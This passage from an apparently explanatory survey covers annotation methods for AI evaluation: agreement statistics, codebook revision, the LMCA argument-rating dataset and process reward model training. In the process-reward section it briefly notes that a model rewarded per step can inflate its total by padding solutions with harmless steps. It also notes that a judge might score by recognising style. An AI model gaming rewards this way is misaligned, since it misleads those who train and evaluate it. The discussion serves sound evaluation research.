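Beesetty reports other limits. The study covers eight basic problems in school mathematics, one category that he defined himself, and one original prompt. He chose the 179 answers partly according to the judge model's labels, so the rates in that sample don't describe all 2,316. Each round had only one reviewer per language, so the study can't separate a reviewer's strictness from a difference between languages. Both sets of reviewers saw the same example and may have agreed because they copied its narrow reading of the category. The judge model also graded 195 of its own answers. Disagreement about individual answers doesn't prove that a ranking of the models would change, and Beesetty presents the wider lesson for other error schemes as a hypothesis.

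### Separating ambiguity from judge-model error

Beesetty compared people's labels with each other before attributing disagreement to the judge model. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, try to quantify that comparison. Their method applies to scores on an ordered scale that already have agreed reference labels. Two new annotators label a small sample using the same instructions as the model, and the researchers count how often the annotators and the model each differ from the reference labels. They treat a difference of one level as a boundary error and a larger difference as a conceptual error.

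If people make boundary errors at a rate *h* and the model makes them at a rate *m*, the method attributes this much of the model's rate to the task:

task error = *m* × *h* / (*h* + *m*)

The rest counts as the model's own error. Suppose people are one level off in 10% of cases and the model in 30%. The task error is then 30 × 10/40 = 7.5 percentage points, and the model's own error is 22.5 points. The calculation for conceptual errors is the same.

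Xu and colleagues tested this on four tasks from education, such as rating how far a teacher's reply builds on what a student said. Two graduate students each labelled 40 items per task. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, the task error changed by less than one percentage point on every task, while the models' own errors fell. Better prompts had a similar effect. Xu and colleagues conclude that the task error is close to a minimum that neither better models nor better prompts can lower.

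But the formula itself produces much of this stability. If the error rate of the model in the example falls from 30% to 20%, the model's own error falls by 9.2 points and the task error by only 0.8, whatever the real causes were. When a model is as accurate as the people, the formula still attributes half of its errors to the model. The formula also uses only the overall rates, so it would give the same result if the people and the model had made their mistakes on different items. Comparing the model's errors with the people's disagreements item by item would be more informative. If the model errs mainly on items that divide the people, the task is probably ambiguous or the instructions are unclear. If it errs where the people agree, its prompt or its ability is the more likely cause.

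The distinction between near and distant errors still helps in choosing a remedy. Xu and colleagues suggest adding examples near the boundary when labels are off by one level, and rewriting the definition when they are off by more. In the task about teachers' replies, where people were mostly off by one level, adding 200 labelled examples substantially improved the model's accuracy. In a task where people's errors were mostly larger, better prompts hardly helped. Four tasks are too few to establish a pattern, and the method needs correct reference labels, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge may not exist for complex concepts.

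### Measuring again on fresh items

After revising the codebook, a team has to freeze it and measure agreement on items that nobody has discussed. *Locating acts of mechanistic reasoning in student team conversations* (Gili, Nistala and colleagues, 2026) shows why, with kappas from before and after a revision. The paper studies conversations between engineering students, not AI outputs, but its labels concern reasoning. A professor and a postdoctoral researcher labelled a conversation about how long it would take to cover a ski resort in artificial snow. For each utterance, they marked whether the student was identifying the things involved (entities), their properties, what they do, and so on.

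The two analysts disagreed most often about entities. The student who said "I don't know the density of water in a snow gun" mentioned water but was asking about one of its properties. One analyst could reasonably count every mention as identifying an entity, while the other counted only remarks meant to identify one. The analysts discussed their disagreements, clarified the codebook, and separately relabelled about half of the conversation.

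| Category | Kappa before | Kappa after |
|---|---|---|
| Phenomenon to explain | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Initial conditions | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| Entities | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Activities | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Properties | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Spatial organization | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Most advanced category in the utterance | 0.46 | 0.64 |

The last row matters most because the team used that label to train a model. Its rise from 0.46 to 0.64 may reflect the new codebook's clearer rules, but both columns cover the same 181 utterances, so the analysts may also have remembered their earlier decisions. The table doesn't separate the two effects. The fall in the first row is less serious than it looks because the category is rare, and the percentages imply that disagreements rose only from one to about five.

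Gili and colleagues say stronger evidence would require a third person who had not joined the discussions, and another round on a new problem. They didn't have the resources for either. The postdoctoral researcher wrote the rules for the remaining problems and labelled those conversations alone, so the 0.64 gives little information about most of the training labels.

A higher kappa after the revision could be due to easier items or more practice, even on a fresh sample. To isolate the effect of the revision, a designer could train new annotators, randomly giving half of them the old codebook and half the new one, and have everyone label the same fresh items.

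*Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency* (2026) describes a common compromise. The team used about 50 pilot items to find missing rules, revised the guidelines, and then had five people independently label each item in the main set. All five chose different labels for only about 1% of the items. The paper treats this as evidence that the remaining disagreements do not come from unclear guidelines, but an unclear boundary between two categories would split the annotators between those two and hardly ever produce five different labels. Better evidence would be which categories the annotators confused and the reasons they gave for their labels.

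If agreement on the fresh items is still too low, the team can revise the codebook again, but it will need new items to test that revision. It should also report every round, because a team that keeps drawing new samples of 50 until one passes a threshold will eventually get a passing sample by chance.

### Conventions that only one group knows

Fresh items don't remove the shared understanding that annotators have built up in their discussions. Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023), in *Common Law Annotations*, compare this to common law, in which each country's courts build up their own rules from precedent. They asked each of six pairs of researchers to write guidelines for scoring chatbots' replies from 1 to 5. Every pair received the same brief definitions of three qualities: how appropriate a reply is, how much information it contains and how humanlike it is.

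Two of the groups labelled 50 replies, discussed their disagreements and labelled the same 50 again, repeating this until their average weighted kappa reached 0.7. When they moved on to 50 new replies, agreement fell in both groups, as one would expect if part of the earlier rise applied only to the replies they had discussed. They needed fewer repetitions to reach 0.7 the second time, so some of what they had learned carried over to the new replies. The other four groups moved to new replies after every discussion, and none reached 0.7.

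Annotators in the two groups that reached the threshold agreed more within their own group than across groups, because the groups had settled on different rules. To score information, one group judged how specific a reply was, while the other considered its length and whether it was factually correct. A long, vague reply could therefore score high in one group and low in the other, even with a good kappa within each group. The groups agreed better with each other on appropriateness, which both understood as whether the reply made sense in the conversation.

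Some of the other groups arrived at the same rules as each other. When judging whether a reply was humanlike, two groups ignored the preceding conversation, so a reply that repeated an earlier line could still score well. Another two took the conversation into account and marked such replies down. Both rules are reasonable readings of a vague definition, so a new annotator can't tell from the definition which one to use.

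Lee and colleagues then gave each group's written guidelines to paid online workers who had agreed well with the researchers in a trial. The table shows kappas among workers who used the first two groups' guidelines.

| Workers compared | Appropriate | Information | Humanlike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both using group 1's guidelines | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Both using group 2's guidelines | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
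| One using each | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

Even among workers using the same guidelines, agreement was far below 0.7. Some workers may have been careless, but the researchers had probably also relied on understandings they hadn't written into the guidelines. On information, workers using group 1's guidelines agreed with each other slightly less than they did with workers using the other group's guidelines.

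The study is limited because all the researchers who labelled replies were co-authors, only two groups used the full procedure, and scores for chatbot replies are vaguer than a label such as "first error at step 3". Lee and colleagues also deliberately kept the definitions short to give the groups freedom. A detailed codebook should leave less room for annotators to apply their own rules, though even after agreeing on one, Gili and colleagues' analysts still disagreed about what counts as identifying an entity.

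Some conventions are harmless, such as Hard2Verify's rule that a missing case counts against the last step of a proof. The rule is arbitrary, but it is written down and doesn't affect whether the proof passes. Other conventions, such as using length to measure information, change what the score means. Designers should therefore record which disagreement led to each rule added after a discussion, and why the team chose that rule, so that outsiders can judge whether it still fits the label's original purpose.

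To find unwritten conventions, a team can have two qualified outsiders label the same new items as the original annotators. If the outsiders disagree with each other much more than the original annotators do, the team is probably relying on rules that are missing from the codebook. If the outsiders agree with each other but not with the team, the codebook is clear but the team is applying it differently.

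## Rating arguments that have no answer key

Cooper and colleagues built LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset for questions without an answer key, such as whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory. Annotators rate arguments instead of conclusions. Each item pairs a position, such as a short case for a voting system, with a critique of it.

The September 2025 version has 951 rated critiques of 442 positions. Language models wrote 478 of the critiques. The positions come mostly from books, magazines, blogs and coursework, and their topics include philosophy, politics, AI safety and decision theory, which studies how to choose rationally. An annotator spends about 5 to 15 minutes on a short position and critique.

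The scheme is based on the premise that people can agree on arguments more easily than on conclusions. Experts in mathematics and medicine agreed more easily on conclusions, but they had a reference answer. Cooper and colleagues add that an argument is easier to judge if the annotator knows which considerations the position already accounts for, and that judging one quality at a time sometimes helps.

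### The seven ratings

Annotators give every critique seven ratings between 0 and 1.

| Rating | Question | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly would the position suffer if the claims under attack were false? | Not at all | It would collapse |
| Strength | How far does the critique refute the claims it attacks? | Not at all | Completely |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true? | None | All |
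| Clarity | After some effort, can a reader tell what the critique is arguing? | Hardly at all | Yes, reasonably precisely |
| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing to the argument? | None | All |
| Single issue | Does the critique keep to one issue? | No, it raises several independent ones | Yes |
| Overall | How good is the critique, all things considered? | It poses no real problem, or makes no sense | It refutes the position and is well made |

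Annotators set the overall rating by multiplying strength by centrality and then adjusting the result. Insight and good writing might raise a critique from 0.5 to 0.6, while a perfect refutation in unclear text full of errors might get only 0.5.

Correctness does not measure how much a critique weakens the position it attacks. A critique whose remarks are all true but irrelevant can have a correctness of 1 without weakening the position at all. A critique with one good argument and several bad ones is less correct but normally keeps its strength.

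The rubric also has boundary rules, much like a codebook. A critique gets a very low score if it refutes only one of two equally plausible readings of a position. An appeal to authority, such as "most philosophers reject dualism", adds no strength, and neither does a point that is "priced in", meaning that anyone who held the position would obviously know it already. If the position recommends a policy for its advantages, merely replying that policies can have downsides should probably get a strength of 0.

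### Centrality and strength as changes of mind

Both ratings describe how far someone who initially accepts the position should change their mind. Suppose the position is that a train will probably be late because either snow or a drivers' strike would delay it, and each has an independent 50% chance of happening. The chance that neither happens is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, so the chance of a delay is 75%.

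If a critique attacked only the forecast of snow and succeeded completely, the strike would still leave a 50% chance of a delay. The drop from 75% to 50% is a third of the original probability, so the centrality is 1/3. The rubric uses the same numbers for two abstract claims, X and Y.

If the critique proves that it won't snow, its strength is 1 and the product of the two ratings is 1/3. If the critique only halves the chance of snow, to 25%, its strength is 0.5 and the product is 1/3 × 0.5 = 1/6. The chance of a delay is then 1 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%, which is also 1/6 lower than 75%.

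Another critique might attack both the snow and the strike but succeed only on the snow. Its centrality is 1, because the position would have nothing left if both attacks worked. Its strength is 1/3, because the attack on the snow does only a third of the possible damage. The product is again 1/3, so the failed attack on the strike does not change the product, although it lowers correctness.

Annotators often can't tell how to divide a critique's overall effect between its ratings for centrality and strength. Suppose a critique says that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, is bad because it fails a supposedly vital criterion. The critique proves the failure, but the criterion doesn't matter much. If the target is the claim that approval voting is a good system, the critique is central but weak. If the target is the claim that approval voting meets the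 criterion, the critique is strong but marginal. The product of the two ratings is low in both cases.

Four annotators rated a critique arguing that voters still have to think strategically under approval voting. Emery Cooper gave it 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, and another annotator gave it 0.34 and 0.94. Their strength ratings are far apart, but the products of centrality and strength are close, at 0.34 and 0.32. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare only the product, and don't try to settle differences on either rating alone. They kept both ratings in the rubric because separating them helped annotators think about a critique and understand each other's ratings.

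### Two critiques that differ by one premise

One position in the dataset is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers think is impossible. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three annotators gave this critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05. The word does appear in the premise, but the premise is only a statement of what Aunt Dahlia believes, and someone could accept it while thinking she is wrong about Bertie.

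A second critique opens with the same sentence but places the "ought" in the other premise. The argument works only if "all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true" implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do, which is a moral claim. The same annotators gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

Both critiques are clear, keep to one issue and attack the core of the position, so everyone gave both a centrality of 1. An annotator can tell the good critique from the bad one only by working out what each premise means. Claude Opus 4, a leading model in 2025, gave the bad critique 0.9 on the grounds that the first premise contained unstated moral content.

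This is an easy case for the premise about arguments, because the dispute is over what a sentence implies and the annotators' views on ethics hardly matter. The annotators still differed slightly on correctness. The bad critique correctly concedes that the argument is logically valid, so a literal reading of the rubric would put its correctness above 0. One annotator gave it 0.20 and the other two gave it 0.

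### Two ways to compare ratings

The first measure that Cooper and colleagues use is a weighted distance between two sets of ratings. Each name below stands for the absolute difference on that rating:

distance = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

For Claude Opus 4's mistake about Aunt Dahlia, with Cooper's ratings as the reference, the calculation looks like this.

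| Rating | Cooper | Claude Opus 4 | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Centrality × strength | 1 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Clarity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Correctness | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Dead weight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Single issue | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Distance | | | | | 0.73 |

Caspar Oesterheld, who differed from Cooper only by giving 0.20 for correctness, is 0.02 away from her.

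When the reference annotator rates clarity below 0.5, the distance is instead half the difference in overall rating plus half the difference in clarity, because someone who can't understand a critique can't reliably rate its strength. If the human annotator gives 0.1 overall and 0.3 for clarity, and the model gives 0.4 and 0.8, the distance is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.40.

A distance of this kind partly depends on how high a model's ratings tend to be. The average overall rating in the dataset is a little over 0.3, so a model that gives most critiques low ratings has an advantage even if it can't distinguish strong critiques from weak ones. On squared error, a similar measure, only a few of the best models of 2025 did better than giving every critique the average rating.

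The second measure, the weighted pairwise ranking error, avoids this because it uses only the order in which a model ranks critiques of the same position. For example, Cooper might give three critiques overall scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3, while a model gives them 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6.

| Pair, by Cooper's rating | Model's ratings | Order | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.7 and 0.5 | Right | 0 |
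| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.7 and 0.6 | Right | 0 |
| 0.4 and 0.3 | 0.5 and 0.6 | Wrong | 0.1 |

The penalty for each pair the model puts in the wrong order is the difference between the human's two ratings, so the average penalty here is 0.1/3 = 0.033. Without the weights, one wrong pair in three would give 0.33, even though Cooper barely preferred one critique to the other. If the model gives both critiques the same rating, the penalty is half the human's difference. (The formula printed in the paper uses half the model's own difference, which would always be 0 in a tie, but the paper's worked example shows that the human's difference is intended.) The final figure is the average over all positions.

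The ranking error excludes positions that have only one critique, and it can't show whether a model's 0.9 means the same as an expert's 0.9. To learn whether a model can write a strong critique, a developer needs the absolute rating, and therefore the distance.

### The validation test

To find out how much experts agree, Cooper and colleagues took a random set of 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all of them, a fifth rated the first 43 and a sixth the first 23. They rated independently, then discussed and revised their ratings in two meetings totalling seven to eight hours, and also in writing. They were told to change a rating only because of a point about the critique itself, not merely because others disagreed.

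The table gives the average weighted distance from the mean of the final ratings. Ranges run from the closest annotator to the furthest.

| Ratings | All 52 critiques | The 23 that all six rated |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' first ratings | 0.081 to 0.127 | 0.064 to 0.149 |
| Annotators' final ratings | 0.058 to 0.069 | 0.044 to 0.065 |
| GPT-5, the best model tested | 0.169 | 0.153 |

The annotators' final ratings are much closer together than GPT-5's ratings are to any consensus, but this comparison favours the annotators in two ways. First, the mean includes each annotator's final ratings, which pulls it towards them, but it doesn't include GPT-5's. With four to six annotators, each one's distance from the mean of the others would be roughly a quarter larger, or about 0.07 to 0.09. Second, GPT-5 was not given the arguments that changed the annotators' minds.

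First ratings make a fairer comparison. On all 52 critiques, every annotator's first ratings were closer to the final mean than GPT-5's. On the smaller set, the annotator furthest from that mean, at 0.149, was hardly closer to it than GPT-5.

Cooper's ratings show how much an annotator can improve without discussion. Her first ratings were 0.123 from the final mean, near the worst of the group, perhaps because she had made many of them under earlier versions of the rubric. The other annotators may also have taken more care, because they usually knew which critiques belonged to the test and she didn't. Before she saw anyone else's ratings, she rechecked most of her own, and her distance fell to 0.077. She could consult judge models' ratings while rechecking, but felt that they helped little compared with looking again. A team that doesn't have time for eight hours of meetings could therefore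 get much of the benefit by having annotators rate everything twice.

### Why the experts disagreed

Most of the large initial disagreements arose because annotators read the position or the critique differently, or disagreed about how much detail a critique needs to count as a refutation. Some were about whether a line of argument was right. Large gaps in correctness ratings often came from bad estimates of how much of a text was true, and the annotators settled those quickly. Cooper and colleagues give no counts for these causes, so the order of importance is their impression.

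Annotators disagreed especially about vague critiques. Language models sometimes produce a good point, seemingly by accident, followed by text that shows a misunderstanding of it, and annotators disagreed about how much credit the point deserved. They also disagreed about what a reader should know. In one example, the position is that selecting a deaf embryo is morally similar to deafening a newborn, and the critique relies on the view that an act is wrong only if it harms some particular person. Many people find this view plausible at first, but it faces well-known objections in philosophy, and an annotator who considers them will give the critique a lower rating than one who doesn't.

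After the discussion, the ratings for the vast majority of the large disagreements were within 0.3 of each other. Three disagreements remained larger than that. In one case, the annotators had read the text differently and still found each other's readings implausible.

The second concerned the position that poverty doesn't make anyone less free, because only interference by other people restricts freedom. The critique was that it seems odd to call someone born without legs free to walk but someone whose government removed their legs at birth unfree, when both have lived with the same limits. Cooper did not find this very compelling and rated the critique 0.35 overall. The other three gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78.

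In the third case, the position is that the state should make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by moving households and compensating them. The critique is that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Overall ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. The annotators disagreed about whether someone holding the position would have already accounted for this objection. Anyone who proposes forced relocation presumably knows that it limits choice, but the position never mentions the loss of autonomy, so a reader could also think the critique identifies a real omission.

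### Whether arguments are easier to judge

The best evidence for the premise is that annotators with opposite views about whether one critique's conclusion was correct still ended up largely agreeing on how strong the critique was. Cooper and colleagues also found that differences of interpretation caused far more disagreement than differences over the underlying philosophical question.

But the premise compares how far people agree on ratings with how far they agree on conclusions, and the test measured only agreement on ratings. The same people could have given each position's conclusion a probability before and after the discussion. If those probabilities had stayed further apart than the ratings, the premise would have much better support. A gap of 0.3 is also quite large on this scale, since the rubric uses 0.5 for a significant problem and 1 for a refutation.

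Annotators can't entirely keep their views about conclusions out of their ratings either. Some positions depend on one contested claim, such as that God exists, and a critique may just dispute that claim. The annotator then has to take a view on the claim to rate the critique's strength and correctness. The problem is subtler in the disagreement about freedom, where people who already think poverty restricts freedom are more likely to share the intuition about the two people without legs.

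The evidence supports the refinement about context. Disputes over what a reader should know, or over what the position already accounts for, arise because the position leaves its background unstated, so longer positions should produce fewer of them. The evidence for judging one quality at a time is weaker. On the critique of approval voting, the four overall ratings lay between 0.27 and 0.35, while the strength ratings ranged from 0.55 to 0.94. Annotators also found strength hard to rate precisely between about 0.2 and 0.8, where they sometimes differed by up to 0.3 without being able to name a reason. Near the ends of the scale, they could usually give a reason even for the difference between 0.01 and 0.1.

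### One main annotator and a small team

Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the 2025 version. A single annotator applies one standard throughout, which helps when ranking critiques, but it also means that a model's score mostly measures how well it predicts one person. For the critique about freedom, a model that exactly matched the annotator Chi Nguyen's ratings would be 0.31 away from Cooper's, although two other annotators roughly agreed with Nguyen.

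Other people's ratings of larger parts of the dataset show how much this matters. This table uses Cooper's first ratings, made before any discussion or checking, as the reference.

| Annotator | Critiques | Annotator's distance from Cooper | GPT-5's distance from Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

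These figures also reduce much of the worry that agreement in the validation test came from discussion. LMCA keeps the original ratings, and Cooper's colleagues were closer to her original ratings than GPT-5 was. But GPT-5's distance was only 1.3 to 1.5 times theirs, a much smaller gap than that between 0.169 and the final ratings in the test.

Cooper also rechecked the ratings on which she differed most from the best judge models. Any changes will usually bring her ratings closer to theirs, so the recheck may slightly inflate the models' scores.

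The comparison with colleagues can't show whether outsiders would agree. The four people who rated the whole validation set work together, and they may share assumptions about what makes an argument good. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) describes an extreme case in which online workers and experts each rated summaries consistently, but the two groups' ratings were almost unrelated. One worker's ratings predicted the other workers' ratings with correlations of about 0.62, while a panel of three experts predicted them with correlations of at most 0.07.

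Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other annotators might have produced different results, though two groups of philosophers would surely have more in common than experts and online workers do. The 52 critiques would be convenient for a test with outside annotators.

### Critiques that show who wrote them

Except for some early critiques, the annotators did not see who had written each one, but Cooper and colleagues say it is often obvious when a language model wrote the text. Models wrote a disproportionate share of the weak critiques, while the team's own long critiques are almost always strong.

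Annotators who expect a model's critique to be bad may rate it lower than the same argument from a person. A judge model could also score well by recognising a critique's style without following its argument.

There is some evidence on the second problem. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a post from August 2026, looked at critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, rated 29% of the model-written ones and 10% of the human-written ones at 0.9 or higher. So it wasn't treating machine style as a sign of weakness, and it may even have mistaken fluency for quality. A version of the model trained on the experts' ratings kept its advantage when the researchers reworded the critiques, so wording alone can't explain what it had learned.

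The way the team chose critiques may also explain part of the 29%. It had judge models rate many machine-written critiques, then picked mainly from those on which the best judges disagreed. It added some that the judges had rated highly, rightly or wrongly. Such critiques are harder for models than ordinary ones, so the gap between GPT-5 and the experts may be smaller on arguments not selected this way. The post describes the selection as fairly weak, at least for Qwen, because the team did not choose critiques to fool that model in particular.

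The first problem, bias in the human ratings, is still open. To measure it, a team could have an editor rewrite a sample of human and model critiques in the same style. The team could then randomly assign the original and edited versions to different annotators and see whether the model critiques get higher ratings after editing.

### The 2026 version and its human ceiling

The dataset has grown since the paper. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. Cooper rated all but 16 of the critiques. If every critique has at least one rating, at most 679 can have a second, so more than half of the critiques still have only one rater.

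| | September 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | 442 | 560 |
| Critiques | 951 | 1,461 |
| Ratings | 1,458 | 2,140 |
| Rated by Cooper | 946 | 1,445 |
| Main measures | Weighted distance and ranking error | Correlation with the experts' overall ratings |

The main measure has changed too. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the LMCA score is now the Pearson correlation between a model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100. A model no longer benefits from guessing the right average rating across critiques, but it would still score 100 if it gave every critique half the experts' average rating.

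The estimated human ceiling is a correlation of about 0.85, or a score of 85. It is below 100 because the experts' ratings contain errors that even a perfect judge could not predict. If those errors are random, the best possible correlation is the square root of the ratings' reliability (the share of their variation that comes from real differences in quality). A ceiling of 0.85 therefore implies a reliability of 0.85², or about 0.72.

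The ceiling of 85 can mislead in either direction. If the annotators share a mistaken view, their agreement will look like accuracy, and a model that is right where they are wrong will score below 85. A model that learns Cooper's habits as an annotator could score above 85 without judging arguments any better than she does.

In the 2025 paper, GPT-5 came first on both measures. Its distance from the human ratings was 0.211, over 933 critiques, and its ranking error was 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. Extra "thinking" before answering made little difference. It cut Claude Opus 4.1's ranking error from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. By August 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had a much lower ranking error of 0.050, according to *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, though this came from a small test that may have used different critiques.

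On the new measure, the best models were still well below 85 on August 10, 2026, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expected them to start approaching the ceiling about a year later. The top figure they report, 73.6 for Claude Opus 5, is from an index that combines LMCA (60%) with tests of logical consistency (20%) and decision theory (20%). The best models have nearly mastered the decision theory questions. If Opus 5 scored about 97 on those and between 50 and 90 on consistency, its LMCA score would be between about 60 and 74.

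Outside researchers can request the dataset but can't reproduce the published distances exactly, because the prompt behind them has not been released. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used a shared portion with 287 positions and 763 critiques, all written by people, which removes machine style as a cue. The researchers wrote their own prompt, so they compared models only before and after training, under that same prompt, and not with the published distances.

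## Training a process reward model on step labels

When annotators label individual steps, developers can use the labels to train a process reward model, which assigns each step a probability of being correct. LMCA's annotators, by contrast, rate whole critiques.

### Turning labels into a loss

A loss is a number that measures how badly the probabilities fit the labels, and training adjusts the model in many small steps to reduce it. The usual choice is cross-entropy, shown here as in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*:

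loss = −(1/K) × Σ [yₜ log qₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − qₜ)]

K is the number of labelled steps, and Σ adds up the bracket over those steps. yₜ is the label of step t, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. qₜ is the model's probability that the step is right, and log is the natural logarithm. Because yₜ is either 1 or 0, one of the two terms in the bracket is always zero. A right step adds −log qₜ to the sum, and a wrong step adds −log(1 − qₜ).

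| Step | Label | Model's probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 12 = 36 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 36 + 5 = 41 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 41 + 4 = 45 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| So 45 are left | 0 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

The average penalty for the pens trace is 0.16. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the model had given step 3 a probability of 0.90, that step's penalty would have been 2.30, about ten times its actual penalty.

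A second version uses only the position of the first error, j. Gadetsky and colleagues write the logarithm of its probability as

log P(j) = log(1 − qⱼ) + the sum of log qₜ over all steps before j

and the loss is this number with a minus sign. If the solution has no error, the first term drops out and the sum covers every step. In the pens trace j is 3, so P(3) = 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.74 and the loss is 0.29. Step 4 plays no part.

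If annotators stop at the first error, the two versions contain the same terms and differ only by a constant factor. The choice matters when annotators also label later steps. In the table, step 4 accounts for more than half of the penalty, although it only repeats the mistake in step 3.

### From step scores to a choice

To compare whole solutions, a developer must combine the step scores into one number. For the pens trace, the product is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.20 × 0.30, or about 0.056, and the minimum is 0.20. If each score is the probability that a step is right given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the solution has no errors. If the labels instead record whether all the steps so far are right, the last score already covers the whole solution, and multiplying the scores counts the chance of an early error several times.

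The product also penalises length. A 20-step solution that scores 0.97 on every step has a product of 0.54, while a four-step solution with three scores of 0.98 and one of 0.80 has a product of 0.75. Ranking by product therefore favours the short solution, although ranking by minimum score would favour the long one.

Suppose a model writes five solutions to the pens problem. Three answer 45, with total scores of 0.06, 0.10 and 0.20, and two answer 37, with total scores of 0.80 and 0.70. A majority vote would choose 45. Taking the highest-scoring solution gives 37, and so does a weighted vote, which adds up the scores for each answer (0.36 for 45 and 1.50 for 37). Uesato and colleagues found that the weighted vote gave an error rate about one percentage point lower than taking the highest-scoring solution.

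Scores can also guide a model while it writes. In one of Uesato and colleagues' training methods, the model proposed 96 versions of each next step and continued from the one with the highest score. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the finished solutions. Reinforcement learning with a reward after each step can discourage "41 + 4 = 45" without discouraging the correct multiplication before it. If these rewards are simply added up, however, a model can raise its total by writing extra harmless steps. Gadetsky and colleagues instead value a solution roughly by its lowest step reward.

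### The first human step labels

Uesato and colleagues showed annotators a school word problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked for the first major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect, or if the model could no longer reach the correct solution without undoing it. Only 21 of 91 candidate annotators passed the entry test. The team later removed four of them because they had agreed with others on less than 75% of the solutions that two people labelled. Removing them discarded about a fifth of the data and left 9,856 step labels on the 1,560 traces.

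Because this dataset was small, the researchers built the process reward model from a reward model they had already trained on outcome labels. The table shows the results when each reward model chose among 96 solutions by the model trained to imitate human solutions.

| Method of choosing | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a bad step |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
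| Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Both reward models were much better than a vote, but the step labels added little to the outcome labels. The difference in bad steps, 0.9 percentage points, is much smaller than the disagreement between annotators. The process reward model's 3.5% could be anywhere from 0.5% to 6.5%, depending on whether one annotator or both had to find the error.

The annotators' agreement may explain part of this. On the training solutions, they agreed on the first error with a kappa of 0.915, which is slightly too high because the team had used the same solutions to decide which annotators to remove. When they judged whether the reasoning was sound in solutions with correct answers, raw agreement was 87% but kappa was only 0.34. If the annotators were equally strict, this implies that when one called such a solution faulty, the other agreed only about 40% of the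 time. Uesato and colleagues think that a wrong answer usually comes from a clear mistake, while mistakes behind a right answer are more subtle. The annotators therefore agreed least on solutions with right answers, where step labels are most useful because an answer key can't catch the mistakes.

### PRM800K

In 2023 OpenAI released PRM800K, with 800,000 step labels on solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Annotators marked each step as positive, neutral or negative and stopped at the first negative one. The team screened annotators with an entry test and mixed quality-control problems into the later work. They flagged the screening and quality-control items in the published records so that other researchers can exclude them.

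The neutral label let OpenAI's researchers postpone deciding how a reward model should score steps that are true but useless, such as "12 is an even number" in the pens problem. They counted neutral steps as positive when they scored solutions. Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, treated them as free of errors but still failing on overall correctness. If a solution's score is the product of its step scores, that choice can give a flawless solution a low score because of one useless step. *VersaPRM* (2025) has a separate "OK" label for accurate steps that are redundant or make only partial progress.

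The team also preferred to label convincing wrong answers, meaning solutions that their current reward model scored highly although the final answer was wrong. Provided the answer key is right, each of these contains a mistake that the reward model failed to detect. Many other wrong solutions contain obvious errors that it already detects, so labelling them adds little to its training. They found that this selection made the labels considerably more effective. However, because it overrepresents unusual failures, researchers cannot use PRM800K to estimate how often the model that wrote the solutions made mistakes. Uesato and colleagues' labels have the same limitation because they cover only problems on which the majority vote was wrong.

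When the process reward model picked one of many solutions to each problem in a representative sample of MATH, its choice was correct for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for an outcome reward model. This is a clearer advantage than on school problems, plausibly because the harder problems take more steps, so a label on the final answer gives less information about any one step.

### Labels from sampled continuations

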